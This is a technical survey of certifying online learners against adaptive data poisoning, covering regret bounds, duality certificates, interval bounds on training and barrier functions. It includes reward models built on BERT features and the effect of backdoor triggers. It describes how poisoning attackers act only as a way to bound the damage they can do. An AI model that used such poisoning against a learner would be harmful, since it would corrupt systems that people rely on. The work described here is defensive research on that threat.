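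H∞ control is designed for the worst possible future disturbances. Hazan and colleagues consider this too pessimistic because most disturbances are milder. A low-regret controller must do nearly as well as the best linear controller on the disturbances that actually occur, including mild ones.

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against an adversary whose costs can always depend on the learner's first move, but in a stable system the effect of old actions fades. If a controller makes a one-dimensional system follow x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), the effect of a disturbance or an extra control input shrinks by a tenth at each step, and after 88 steps less than one ten-thousandth of it remains. If the factor were 1 instead of 0.9, an early mistake would affect every later cost. In general, the proof assumes that a known controller multiplies the size of the state by at most 1 − γ per step,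 after a suitable change of coordinates. The current cost then depends almost entirely on the last H actions, where H is of order (log T)/γ.

Repeating each action in batches gave policy regret of order T^(2/3) under bounded memory alone. Gradient descent on the controller's settings does better because the settings change slowly. They move by about ηH over H rounds, so each actual cost is close to the cost the current settings would have incurred if used throughout. With η of order 1/√T, these differences add up to order √T, apart from factors that depend on H.

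Gradient descent also needs the cost to be convex in the settings, and the cost isn't convex in K. If x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t) and u = −kx, a disturbance from three steps earlier enters the state multiplied by (1 − k)², and older disturbances bring in higher powers of k. The learner therefore keeps the known stabilising controller fixed and adds a weighted sum of recent disturbances to its action. The state is linear in these weights, so the cost is convex in them. If A and B are known, the learner can compute each past disturbance by subtracting Ax(t) + Bu(t) from x(t+1). If the sum includes enough recent disturbances, these policies come close to any suitably stable linear controller.

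When A and B are unknown, the learner spends the first T^(2/3) rounds adding random pushes of +1 or −1 to its actions and measuring how later states respond. Ordinary least squares can give wrong answers here because the disturbances need not average to zero. Independent random pushes avoid this problem because a disturbance sequence fixed in advance can't be correlated with them. The estimation error is of order T^(−1/3), which adds another T^(2/3) of regret over the rest of the run. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret over a million rounds is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for a known system.

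An adaptive attacker could break the estimation step by choosing disturbances that offset the effects of pushes it has already seen. The result for known systems allows adaptive disturbances, but its benchmark is evaluated on the same disturbances the learner faced. The benchmark therefore accounts for how the system would have responded to other actions, but not for how an adaptive attacker would have responded to them.

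Later results make the dependence on stability and disturbances more explicit. *A Spectral Filtering Approach to Regret Analysis of Distributed Online Control* (2026) describes regret as closely related to the controlled system's stability, and reports that policies based on spectral filters depend less strongly on the stability margin γ. *Robust Control of Constrained Linear Systems using Online Convex Optimization* (2026) proves a dynamic regret bound with three terms: a constant, a multiple of the path length, and a multiple of Σ‖w(t)‖, which plays the same role as a corruption budget. The bound holds for any disturbances and any sequence of costs that meet the paper's assumptions.

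### Learning an optimiser by control

A training algorithm is a system with a state, so a controller can adjust how the algorithm learns. *A Nonstochastic Control Approach to Optimization* (Chen and Hazan, 2023) considers a learner that solves N optimisation problems in turn, with T steps for each. The goal is to keep its total loss close to that of the best single optimiser in a given class, used on all N problems.

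Even choosing a learning rate can be a non-convex problem. Suppose a parameter starts at 1 and takes one gradient step on a loss with curvature 1 and another on a loss with curvature 2, both with their minimum at 0. With learning rate η, it ends at (1 − η)(1 − 2η). Rates of 0.5 and 1 both reach the minimum, but every rate between them misses it, so a local search starting at 0.75 would have no basis for choosing a direction.

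Chen and Hazan avoid this difficulty with the disturbance-based policies from nonstochastic control. The state contains the current parameters, the previous parameters and the previous gradient. The control input is an adjustment to the next update, and a known part of the new gradient acts as the disturbance. Starting a new problem is also a disturbance that resets the state. With suitable control inputs, the system can behave like momentum, gradient descent at different learning rates, or methods that rescale the gradient in each direction.

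For convex quadratic losses, the regret against the best optimiser in the class is at most of order √(NT), up to logarithms. For other smooth convex losses, a variant has regret of order (NT)^(3/4) on average. With N = 100 problems of T = 100 steps each, these rates are 0.01 and 0.1 per step, ignoring constants and logarithms.

When the losses change, the theorem assumes that the resulting system is stable, but the paper proves stability only for a fixed quadratic loss. The proof also relies on a small pull of strength δ towards zero at each step. A smaller δ keeps the optimiser closer to the original problem but worsens the constants in the bound. The paper shows that the class includes momentum up to δ, which is at most ½, whereas a momentum of 0.9 is common in practice.

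The benchmark is also weaker than it appears, because a competing optimiser receives pseudo-gradients instead of the true gradients along its own path. Each pseudo-gradient equals the true gradient plus an error that depends on how far the optimiser's previous point was from the learner's. An optimiser that would have taken a very different path is therefore evaluated partly on gradients from points it would not have reached.

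### What a regret bound guarantees about one model

A regret bound limits the total excess loss over all rounds, but a developer usually deploys one particular model. Suppose the excess loss in each round is never negative, as with dynamic regret, and adds up to at most R. Then at most R/α rounds can have an excess loss above α, since more would push the total past R. With R = 300 and α = 0.1, up to 3,000 of T = 10,000 rounds can exceed 0.1. The bound doesn't determine which rounds these are, so they could include the last one before the developer deploys the model.

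Regret against a fixed comparator guarantees even less, because the learner can beat the comparator in some rounds. If it does better by 0.1 in each of 5,000 rounds and worse by 0.16 in each of the other 5,000, the regret is still 300, but half of the rounds exceed the limit. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025), which infers changing parameters from observed decisions, similarly notes that its own dynamic regret bound does not imply that the estimate is correct at any given time.

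If the loss is convex and doesn't change, the developer can deploy the average of all 10,000 parameter vectors. By convexity, its excess loss is at most R/T, or 0.03. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues note that the H∞ norm, which measures gain, also gives tight bounds on a method's total excess loss, and through it on the loss of the averaged parameters. Averaging doesn't give this guarantee when the losses change, because a model that did well on earlier losses may do badly on the current one.

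A bound on the state applies to every round. Suppose the mean estimator starts at the correct value, all the clean data equal that value, and an attacker can alter each point by at most 0.4. The input-to-state bound then keeps the estimate within 0.4 of the correct value, so the excess loss in each round is at most 0.08, below the limit of 0.1, however long the run. Yet the excess loss could total almost 800 over 10,000 rounds, well above the 300 in the regret example, so neither guarantee implies the other.

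Some algorithms have both kinds of guarantee. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (2026) studies a learner that controls an unknown linear system under safety constraints. Its regret is of order √T with high probability, up to logarithmic factors, and each constraint holds with probability at least 1 − δ at every time step. The paper proves the constraint guarantee separately because the constraints apply at each step and low total cost would not ensure them. With δ = 0.05, this guarantee still allows an average of up to 500 violations of a constraint in 10,000 steps.

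## Can the damage from an adaptive attacker be bounded in advance?

A gain bound covers every way of timing an attack, so it can be loose when poisoned points arrive at random. Bose and colleagues derive a certificate for an adaptive attacker whose points arrive at random, at a contamination rate ε. The certificate bounds the learner's long-run average loss under the strongest such attack, and a developer can compute it without simulating any attacks. An earlier version, in *Certifying Robustness to Adaptive Data Poisoning* (Bose, Udell and colleagues, 2024), covered only mean estimation.

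### From the attacker's problem to a bound

The attacker faces a Markov decision process whose state is θ and whose action is the poisoned point z. Its goal is to maximise the long-run average of loss(θ). The objective includes no penalty for large alterations, so only the feasible set limits the attacker's choice of z.

If the attacker follows a fixed policy, the learner eventually spends a stable share of its time at each state θ. The average loss is the sum of each state's loss multiplied by its share. The shares must be non-negative and add up to 1, and the learner must enter each state as often as it leaves. The average loss and these conditions are all linear in the shares, so the best attack can be found by solving a linear program. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2019) trace this formulation to Manne in 1960 in *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming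 Dual*.

Every linear program has a dual, which assigns a value to each constraint. Suppose a learner is either good, with loss 0, or bad, with loss 1. A bad learner recovers with probability 0.1 per step, and the attacker can spoil a good one with probability 0.05 per step. If p is the share of time spent in the bad state, balance requires 0.05(1 − p) = 0.1p, so p = 1/3. In the dual, let the bad state have value x and the good state have value 0. The loss plus the expected change in value is then 0.05x in the good state and 1 − 0.1x in the bad state. For any x, the larger of these two numbers is an upper bound on the average loss. At x = 5 the bound is 0.5, and at x ≈ 6.67 both numbers equal 1/3, which is the exact average loss.

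For a learner with parameters θ, the price becomes a function λ(θ), and the bound is

average loss ≤ sup over θ and allowed z of { E[λ(θ')] + loss(θ) − λ(θ) }

Here θ' is the next state, "sup" means the least upper bound, and the expectation covers both the chance that the point is clean and the randomness of clean points. Bose and colleagues prove this by duality, but it also follows from adding up the steps. Call the right-hand side B. Whatever the attacker does at a given θ,

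loss(θ) ≤ B + λ(θ) − E[λ(θ')]

Over T steps the intermediate values of λ cancel, which leaves

Σ E[loss(θ(t))] ≤ BT + λ(θ(0)) − E[λ(θ(T))]

Dividing by T gives the result, as long as λ is bounded below on the parameters the learner can reach. The one-step inequality holds after any history, so the bound covers attackers who use the whole past.

The function λ resembles a Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to prove stability and which acts like an energy that falls at every step until the system comes to rest. But λ has to fall on average only where the loss exceeds B, and it may rise where the loss is lower, so it proves a limit on average loss and not convergence. The idea is older than its use against poisoning. Glynn and Zeevi, in *Bounding Stationary Expectations of Markov Processes*, use a similar "mean drift" inequality for random systems. *Optimal bounds and extremal trajectories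 for time averages in nonlinear dynamical systems* (2017) proves that, for systems governed by differential equations, the best functions of this kind give bounds as close to the true maximum as desired.

For the attacker's problem, the bound is also exact under conditions that guarantee strong duality. The ideal λ(θ) measures how much more future harm the attacker can do from θ than from some reference state. Finding the ideal λ exactly is as hard as finding the best attack, but a poor choice of λ still gives a valid bound, though a looser one.

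### The scalar mean estimator

In this example, the mean estimator has η = 0.1, the clean data have mean 0 and variance 1, the contamination rate is 5%, and poisoned points are limited to |z| ≤ 3. The loss is the squared error θ², and the candidate function is λ(θ) = aθ².

1. The next estimate is 0.9θ plus 0.1 times the point received. That point has mean 0.05z and mean square 0.95 + 0.05z², where z is the attacker's choice. The expected square of the next estimate is therefore 0.81θ² + 0.009θz + 0.0095 + 0.0005z².
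2. Multiplying this by a, adding θ² and subtracting aθ² gives the expression to maximise: (1 − 0.19a)θ² + 0.009aθz + 0.0005az² + 0.0095a.
3. For positive a, the worst z is 3 with the same sign as θ. The expression becomes −(0.19a − 1)θ² + 0.027a|θ| + 0.014a.
4. This has a finite maximum only if a exceeds 1/0.19, or about 5.26. The maximum is at |θ| = 0.0135a/(0.19a − 1), and its value is

B(a) = 0.014a + 0.00018225a²/(0.19a − 1)

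| a | Certified mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.131 |
| 6.6 | 0.124 |
| 7 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.160 |

The best value of a is about 6.6, which gives an upper bound of 0.124 on the mean squared error. Since λ is never negative and λ(0) = 0, a learner that starts at 0 has an expected average loss of at most 0.124 over a run of any length. Starting at θ = 3 adds 6.6 × 9/T to the bound, or about 0.06 for a run of 1,000 steps.

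A separate calculation gives the same figure. In the long run the mean squared error M is the same before and after an update, so under the worst attack 0.19M = 0.014 + 0.027E|θ|. Since E|θ| is at most √M, we can replace it by √M and solve to get M ≈ 0.124.

| Situation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.053 |
| Attacker always sends 3 | 0.095 |
| Attacker sends 3 or −3, whichever pushes θ away from 0 | roughly 0.11 |
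| Certificate | 0.124 |

The 0.095 is the sum of a squared shift of 0.15² = 0.0225 and a variance of 0.0725. The third row is an estimate based on normally distributed clean data. No allowed attacker can do more harm than this one, because future harm depends only on |θ| and grows with it. The remaining gap between 0.11 and 0.124 comes from using a quadratic λ. The certificate would be exact only if |θ| were always 0.35, but clean data keep moving the estimate.

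A more flexible λ could narrow the gap. *Bounds for deterministic and stochastic dynamical systems using sum-of-squares optimization* (Fantuzzi and Goluskin, 2015) searches over polynomials and verifies each bound using the fact that a sum of squares can't be negative. In one of its examples, the upper and lower bounds on a long-run average were within 1% of each other.

### Means in several dimensions

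For estimates with many coordinates, Bose and colleagues use a general quadratic, λ(θ) = θᵀAθ + bᵀθ. The clean data are normal with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the attacker may send any point within distance R of μ. The learner may also add random noise to each update, with covariance S that the developer chooses.

The expression to maximise is quadratic in θ and z, but the constraint ‖z − μ‖ ≤ R makes this harder. The proof removes the constraint by adding ν(R² − ‖z − μ‖²) to the expression, for some ν ≥ 0. This term is nonnegative whenever z satisfies the constraint, so the maximum cannot fall and the bound stays valid. If the new expression is strictly concave, its maximum is finite and has a closed form. Choosing the best A, b and ν is a convex problem that standard software can solve.

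The theorem's matrix condition is printed with a sign error. One block subtracts ν where the derivation requires adding it, and no A and ν can satisfy the printed version. With the correct sign, the theorem reproduces the scalar example's value of 0.124.

The corrected problem even has a solution that needs no software. Let τ be the total variance of the clean data, summed over the coordinates, and s the total variance of the added noise. The best certificate M satisfies

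M = η/(2 − η) × [(1 − ε)τ + εR² + s] + 2ε(1 − η)R/(2 − η) × √M

This is the balance equation from the scalar example, again with √M in place of the average distance from the true mean. No other quadratic λ gives a smaller bound, because a hypothetical attacker who always sends a multiple of the current error, with the right average size, would satisfy every balance condition derived from a quadratic λ and would cause exactly this error.

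### Tuning a learner by its certificate

A certificate can also guide the design of the learner. Bose and colleagues choose its settings, such as the learning rate, to minimise

clean loss + κ × certificate

where κ sets the weight given to robustness. Both terms depend on the clean data distribution, which a developer usually doesn't know before an online run. The method therefore averages the sum over related tasks for which data are available, an approach known as meta-learning. The chosen settings should do well on average over such tasks, but this is no guarantee for the next one.

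The formula for M shows how this works for the learning rate of the scalar estimator.

| η | Clean error | Attacker always sends 3 | Certificate | Steps to halve an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.482 | 0.540 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.095 | 0.124 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 693 |

Both terms of the criterion fall as η does, so for any κ the criterion favours the slowest learner. It measures only long-run loss, so it doesn't penalise the learner for starting slowly or lagging behind a changing mean. A developer who needs quick adaptation has to add that requirement separately. The table shows that slow learning can't bring the certificate below 0.0225, because 5% of the data can shift the average by 0.15 at any learning rate. At low rates the certificate is almost exact, since even the simple attack nearly reaches it.

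### Does added noise protect a mean estimator?

Bose and colleagues present the added noise as a defence and tune its covariance S with the same criterion. In a test with 20-dimensional means, they tuned S on 10 randomly drawn normal distributions, then measured the error on 50 others under an attacker that responds to the learner. They compared a learner that added no noise, one that added noise of equal size in every direction, and one that could shape its noise freely. They report that the defence significantly outperformed training without noise across a range of learning rates and contamination rates.

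This result is hard to reconcile with the theory. In the formula, noise affects M only through s, and M always increases with s. In the scalar example, adding noise with variance 1 raises the certificate from 0.124 to 0.188. The error under the attacker who always sends 3 rises from 0.095 to 0.148, and the clean error doubles to 0.105.

The problem isn't a weakness of quadratic certificates, because noise can't reduce the true worst case either. Let W_n(θ) be the largest expected total loss that an attacker can cause over the next n steps, starting from θ. W_0 is zero, and

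W_{n+1}(θ) = loss(θ) + E[W_n(θ')], with z chosen to make the right-hand side as large as possible

Squared error is convex, and the next state θ' is a linear function of the current one. Averages, sums and maxima of convex functions are also convex, so W_{n+1} is convex if W_n is. By induction, every W_n is convex. The average of a convex function over a random point is at least its value at the point's mean, so zero-mean noise cannot lower E[W_n(θ')] at any step, whatever its distribution.

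The printed tuning algorithm leads to the same conclusion. It alternates between computing the certificates for a given S and choosing the S that minimises

η² trace(S) + κ × the average of η² trace(A_i S)

where A_i is the matrix from the certificate for task i. Finite certificates require every A_i to be positive definite, so both terms are positive unless S = 0. The algorithm should therefore choose zero noise on its first pass, which would make all three learners identical.

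The appendix gives the clean error of the noisy learner as η²s, which leaves out the randomness of the clean data and the noise remaining from earlier steps. The correct value is η(τ + s)/(2 − η), so noise adds more error than the appendix states, and the mistake doesn't explain the gain. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, a summary from a co-author's employer, reports the same gain without explaining it. Noise might disrupt an attacker who doesn't respond optimally, but neither text shows that this happened. The source of the gain remains unclear, and anyone who wants to rely on this defence would first need to trace the result in the released code.

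### Linear classifiers

The second theorem covers the linear classifier with hinge loss and regularisation strength σ. As before, z is the features multiplied by the label, with length at most 1. Apart from the shrinkage due to regularisation, a point changes the parameters only if θᵀz ≤ 1. This condition makes the update nonlinear, so the expression to maximise is no longer quadratic. Bose and colleagues replace it with a larger but easier problem in four steps.

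The analysis first limits θ to the invariant ball of radius 1/σ. It then separates the case where the poisoned point triggers an update from the case where it doesn't, computes a certificate for each, and takes the larger. Using a different λ for each case would normally be invalid, since the proof needs one λ for all situations. It's safe here because an attacker who sends z = 0 triggers an update that adds nothing, so the first case already includes the effect of the second.

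Third, each clean point has a switch q that is 1 if the point triggers an update and 0 if it doesn't. Trying every combination of switches would take too long, so the theorem lets q take any value between 0 and 1. Finally, the products of q and θ aren't convex, so the theorem uses a McCormick relaxation, which replaces each product with a new variable w and constrains w with four linear inequalities.

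Each replacement can only raise the maximum, but it may make the bound much looser. Suppose σ = 0.01, so each parameter lies between −100 and 100. If θ = 0, every clean point triggers an update and q should be 1, but the relaxed problem allows any q from about 0.01 to 1. At q = 0.5, w can be anything from −50 to 50, although the product qθ it represents should be 0. The inequalities are exact when q is 0 or 1, so all of this slack comes from switches with values between 0 and 1. Stronger regularisation shrinks the ball and reduces the slack.

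The printed version of the final program leaves out part of two of these four inequalities, and the appendix assumes that w is never negative, which is false whenever a parameter is negative and its switch is on. Either error can make the computed bound too low, so anyone who uses the theorem should rederive the program from the four inequalities. The method is sound, but the published certificates are guaranteed to hold only if the software used the correct constraints.

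The paper also outlines an extension to more than two classes, in which the learner keeps one parameter vector per class and its updates depend in the same way on the differences between these vectors.

### Tests on images and reward models

For the image tests, Bose and colleagues took pairs of classes from MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects and animals). They used a pretrained ResNet18 network to turn each image into features, then reduced these to the 30 directions with the most variation. Only the linear classifier on top learned from the stream. The contamination rate ranged from 1% to 5%, and the attacker tried to raise the hinge loss on clean data.

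They tuned the learning rate and the regularisation strength over a grid of 25 combinations. For the classifier that separates the digits 1 and 7, for instance, they used four other pairs, such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 8. They compared the certificates with three attacks. The first attacker started from a random point, took one large step in the direction that most increased the loss, and moved the result back into the feasible set. The second took many small steps instead. The third flipped the label of an arbitrary data point.

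Even the strongest of these attacks stayed below the certificate, but the paper shows the gap only in plots, without giving numbers, so readers can't tell from the text alone how tight the certificates are. Part of the gap may come from weak attacks, since none of the three plans many steps ahead, and planning made a large difference in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The relaxations account for an unknown part of the rest.

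Tuned settings had lower certificates than the "No Defense" settings, and the attacks did less damage under them. But according to the published captions, Bose and colleagues chose the "No Defense" settings arbitrarily. The comparison shows that the learning rate and regularisation strength affect robustness, but showing that a developer benefits from computing certificates would require a baseline tuned in the ordinary way, for clean loss alone.

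The third set of tests was on reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. The data came from HelpSteer, an open dataset in which people rate answers from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. BERT, a pretrained language model, converted each prompt and answer into features, which were again reduced to 30 directions. The reward was a linear function θᵀx of these features. The results for helpfulness and correctness followed the same pattern as those for images.

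These reward models are closer to classifiers of good and bad answers than to models of the ratings. Bose and colleagues rescaled the ratings to lie between −1 and 1, multiplied the features x by the rescaled rating y, and used the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yθᵀx). A rating of 4 becomes y = 1, and the loss reaches zero once the predicted reward is at least 1. A rating of 3 becomes y = 0.5, and the predicted reward has to reach 2, so the answer with the lower rating needs a higher reward. A rating of 2 becomes y = 0, so it gives the learner no information. The certificate still bounds this hinge loss, but a low hinge loss doesn't mean that the model ranks answers as people did.

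### How far the guarantee reaches

The bound applies to average loss, so the loss at a single step can be much higher. With a certified mean squared error of 0.124, the scalar estimate could be off by 1 or more in up to 12% of steps. Over ten million steps, the attacker can expect about three runs of five poisoned points in a row. Each run lets it move the estimate at least 1.23 away from the correct value, a squared error of 1.5. Like a regret bound, the certificate therefore doesn't limit the error of the one version that a developer releases.

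Random arrival matters even for the average error. If the attacker can send its 50 points out of 1,000 in one block, the mean squared error over the run is about 0.41, more than three times the certified value. The gain bound covers such a block, but it allows a mean squared gap of up to 0.5 between the poisoned and clean estimates. The certificate is lower because it assumes the attacker can't choose when its points arrive. That assumption may be reasonable for a few hostile users among many independent ones, but not for a group that can create accounts and submit its feedback all at once.

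A developer also needs to know the clean distribution. The theorem for means uses its mean and covariance, and the classifier theorem uses a sample of clean points. If the clean data in the scalar example had variance 4 instead of 1, the mean squared error would be 0.21 even with no attacker, above the certified bound of 0.124. A sample that attackers have already poisoned could mislead the developer in the same way.

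Long-run averages may become relevant only after many steps. In the classifier experiments, regularisation alone takes about 4.6 million steps to halve a parameter at the smallest learning rate and regularisation strength, and about 2,300 at the largest. If a simulated attack ends before the learner settles, its damage can stay below the certificate simply because the attack was too short.

Both worked-out theorems concern models that are linear in fixed features. For the image and reward models, the guarantee doesn't cover poisoning of the pretrained network or of the steps that prepare its features. It holds for any feature vector of length at most 1 that the attacker chooses, including vectors that no real image or text would produce, so the bound is looser than necessary.

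The general inequality holds for any update rule, including that of a neural network. Bose and colleagues leave neural networks to future work and suggest that AI systems might help to find λ, since researchers have already trained one to discover Lyapunov functions. The system wouldn't need to be reliable, because every suitable λ gives a valid bound. But someone would still have to prove an upper limit on the expression over all parameters and all allowed data points, which is harder than finding λ for a large network.

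## Can the training of a neural network be certified against poisoning?

Bose and colleagues worked out their duality certificate only for models that are linear in fixed features. For neural networks, another approach follows one training run and bounds where poisoned data could take it. Researchers have done this with intervals, exact optimisation and barrier functions from control theory. Other certificates use many separate models or added noise instead of tracking the path of training.

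### An interval for every parameter

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes a box that contains the whole reachable set, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. The box starts as a single point because the developer knows the initial parameters, and each training update changes it in four steps.

1. Pass the box through the network to get a range of possible outputs for each training example.
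2. Run backpropagation on these ranges to get a range for each example's gradient.
3. For each parameter, find how far an attacker could move the batch's average gradient by changing up to n examples.
4. Update the box with the learning rate and this range of gradients.

The attacker may shift features and labels by up to a set distance, remove examples, or replace them. A replacement example could have a gradient of any size, so if replacement is allowed, the learner has to clip every entry of every gradient to a fixed range.

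After training, the developer checks predictions over the final box. A prediction is stable if the network gives the same class for all parameters in the box, and certified correct if that class is also correct. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples whose predictions are certified correct.

Suppose the scalar mean estimator trains on a batch of four points, 1.2, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, whose mean is 0.2. It starts at θ = 0 with η = 0.1, and an attacker may shift one point by up to 0.4, which changes the mean by at most 0.1. The average gradient is θ minus the mean, so it lies between −0.3 and −0.1, and the first update puts θ between 0.01 and 0.03. If the model predicts "positive" whenever θ is above 0, the attacker cannot change its prediction after this update.

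### Why the intervals widen

In a second update on the same batch, the average gradient lies between −0.29 and −0.07. The method computes the new lower limit from the lowest θ, 0.01, and the highest gradient, −0.07, and the upper limit from the highest θ and the lowest gradient. This gives an interval from 0.017 to 0.059. But the gradient is highest when θ is 0.03, not 0.01, so neither combination can occur, and the true range is 0.019 to 0.057.

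This small error compounds. At each update, the half-width h of the true range becomes 0.9h + 0.01, because the effect of earlier alterations fades, while the half-width of the computed interval becomes 1.1h + 0.01. Interval arithmetic treats the θ inside the gradient as unrelated to the θ in the update, so the learner's pull towards the data widens the interval instead of narrowing it.

| Updates | θ without an attack | True half-width | Computed half-width |
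|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 7 | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.130 | 0.065 | 0.159 |
| 50 | 0.199 | 0.099 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1,378 |

No permitted attack can make θ negative, but the computed interval includes negative values from the eighth update onwards. Making the batch ten times as large, still with one altered point, extends the certificate only from 7 updates to 31, because the interval widens exponentially.

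The mean estimator avoids the problem if its update is written as 0.9θ plus 0.1 times the mean, because θ then appears only once. A neural network's gradient has no such simple form.

The third step adds more slack because it chooses the worst n examples separately for each parameter, while a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes over the data. Guarantees were weaker for wider and deeper networks and for classifiers with more than two classes.

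They measured the slack for a ten-parameter model trained for 14 updates on a two-dimensional problem with 128 training points. The attacker could flip one label. The table shows the combined width of the ten intervals for several ways of computing them.

| Method | Combined width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Linear relaxation of the whole run | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
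| Exact optimisation, one update at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Exact optimisation of the whole run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Solving each update exactly removes less than half of the width. Most of the remaining slack comes from information the box loses between updates, including how its parameters depend on one another. The box also doesn't record which label the attacker flipped, so the update-by-update methods allow a different flip in every batch. Optimising over the whole run allows only one flip in the dataset, so part of its advantage comes from assuming a weaker attacker.

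### Results for networks

The larger experiments all used interval arithmetic, which typically increased training time by less than a factor of two. Most involved only a few updates or trained only part of a network.

The longest training run used about two million records with 11 features to predict household electricity use. The network had one hidden layer of 50 units and trained for a single pass over the data in batches of up to 10,000 records, which took about 205 updates. The bounds on its squared error remained informative even when the attacker could shift all 10,000 records in a batch by up to the permitted distance.

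Sosnin and colleagues pretrained a network with two convolutional layers on retinal scans, then retrained only its last dense layer to recognise a further disease. Each batch of 6,000 scans contained 3,000 with the new disease, and training made two passes over the data. An attacker had to mislabel at least 600 scans per batch before the certified accuracy fell to that of the pretrained model. If the attacker altered pixels instead of labels, shifts above 0.02 in about 500 scans were enough to push the certified accuracy below that level. The guarantee against backdoors was much weaker. Even without poisoned training data, a trigger that changed each pixel by 0.009 reduced the certified accuracy to below 50%.

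A steering network for self-driving cars had four sizes of convolutional layer, with 24 to 64 filters, and dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 units. Only the dense layers learned from the possibly poisoned video. The bound on the steering error worsened as the attacker altered more labels, and it was very sensitive to how far the attacker could move each one.

For MNIST's handwritten digits, the model was linear and used 32 features computed from the images. Each batch contained all 60,000 images, so training took three updates. A majority vote over 3,000 separately trained models gave stronger guarantees against flipped labels than the intervals did at every budget tested, but it took about 20 hours, while the intervals took a few seconds.

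### A budget for every batch

The interval method already covers adaptive attackers who change at most n examples in each batch. The next box contains the result of every permitted change to the next batch, starting from every point in the current box. So if the current parameters lie in the current box, the new parameters lie in the next one, even if the attacker chose the change after seeing the current model. This also holds if training reuses an example in a later pass and the attacker alters it differently the second time.

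The argument above does not depend on when the attacker chooses its changes, so Bose and colleagues are too narrow in classing an earlier version of this method with certificates for attackers who cannot react to the model. Sosnin and colleagues describe the separate budget for each batch as a relaxation that makes the computation manageable, but it also makes the guarantee hold against adaptive attackers. If the attacker can change only n examples in the entire dataset, the certificate still holds but may be very pessimistic.

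A developer who knows only the overall share of poisoned data can sometimes use probability to choose n. If attackers supply 1% of the data at random, a batch of 10,000 contains 100 poisoned examples on average, and only about one batch in a million contains more than 150. This calculation fails if attackers can choose when to send their data. The developer then needs an enforced limit for each batch, such as a cap on the number of examples from new accounts.

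The developer doesn't need a clean copy of the data to use the method. If an attacker shifted or replaced at most n examples per batch, undoing the attack also changes at most n per batch. A parameter box that covers every such change to the received data therefore contains the model that clean data would have produced. If every model in the box makes the same prediction, the clean model does too. This assumes the clean data would have been the same without the attack, which may be false if users respond to the model.

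The same boxes are also useful for handling data deletion requests and protecting privacy. If a prediction is stable under the removal of up to n examples, it stays valid when up to n people ask a company to delete their data. Stable predictions also need less added noise to protect privacy. In three tests, using less noise kept accuracy close to the noise-free level at privacy settings up to ten times as strict as a standard method allowed.

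### Exact answers for small models

Sosnin and colleagues' exact method, published in 2026, avoids the slack by expressing the entire attack as one mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A yes-or-no variable for each training example indicates whether the attacker changed it. Other variables represent the altered data, the parameters after every update, and which units of the network are active. Equations link these variables through each forward pass, backward pass and update. The objective is the attacker's goal, such as the number of errors on a test set.

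Each complete solution the solver finds is an actual attack, and the solver also keeps an upper bound on what any attack could achieve. When the best attack found reaches that bound, it is the worst possible attack and the certificate is exact. If the solver runs out of time, the upper bound is still a valid certificate.

"Exact" applies to one training run with a given random seed, clean dataset and test set. The formulation allows networks with hidden layers, but the experiments used only a single linear layer, with a time limit of one hour per problem.

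| Problem | Training examples | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, two types | 80 | Replace 8 examples |
| Diabetes progression | 320 | Shift 50 labels by up to 0.5 |
| Two interlocking half-moons | 100 | Flip various numbers of labels |

On the half-moons, the solver proved that it had found the worst attack only for five flips or fewer. Trying every combination of four flips means retraining the model about four million times, which is feasible for a tiny model on a graphics processor, while five flips require about 75 million retrainings. In the diabetes example, the worst attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling. On all the classification problems, earlier methods that follow training with looser bounds could not certify any test predictions.

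Hidden layers would make the program far larger, because it needs a yes-or-no variable for each hidden unit, for each example in a batch, at each update. For the electricity network, that is about 50 × 10,000 × 205, or 100 million variables. There may be no efficient way to avoid this difficulty. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study the related problem of finding the smallest number of training labels that would have to change for some linear classifier to fit the whole training set and give a chosen test point the attacker's label. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, so an algorithm that always solved it quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems that researchers believe to be hard.

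They instead split the dataset into small parts, find the minimum number of labels an attacker must change in each part, and add up the results. Any set of label changes that works for the whole dataset also works within each part, so the sum is a lower limit on the true minimum, and it is quick to compute. Changing two labels among thousands was enough for a linear classifier to misclassify one handwritten 0 as a 4.

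Sosnin and colleagues state that their threat model includes attackers who adapt to the evolving model. This is true for a single pass through known data, because the attacker can learn nothing new during the run. But the program gives each altered example one value for the whole run, so if training makes several passes, the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who changes the same example again between passes, as the owner of a web page could between two downloads. It also doesn't cover clean data that the developer hadn't seen when computing the certificate.

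### A barrier that training cannot cross

Control engineers often prove that a system is safe without computing where it can go. They look for a barrier certificate, a function B that separates safe from unsafe states. For a learner, it has to meet three conditions:

- B(θ) ≤ 0 for every possible starting point.
- B(θ) > 0 for every unsafe θ.
- If B(θ) ≤ 0, then B is still at most 0 after an update on any permitted data.

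By induction, B never rises above 0 during training, so the region where B ≤ 0 is an invariant set and the learner never becomes unsafe. The third condition holds for any data the attacker chooses, so a proved barrier also covers adaptive attackers. For example, suppose the mean estimator starts at 0, accepts only points between −2 and 2, and is unsafe when |θ| exceeds 2.5. Then B(θ) = |θ| − 2 meets all three conditions.

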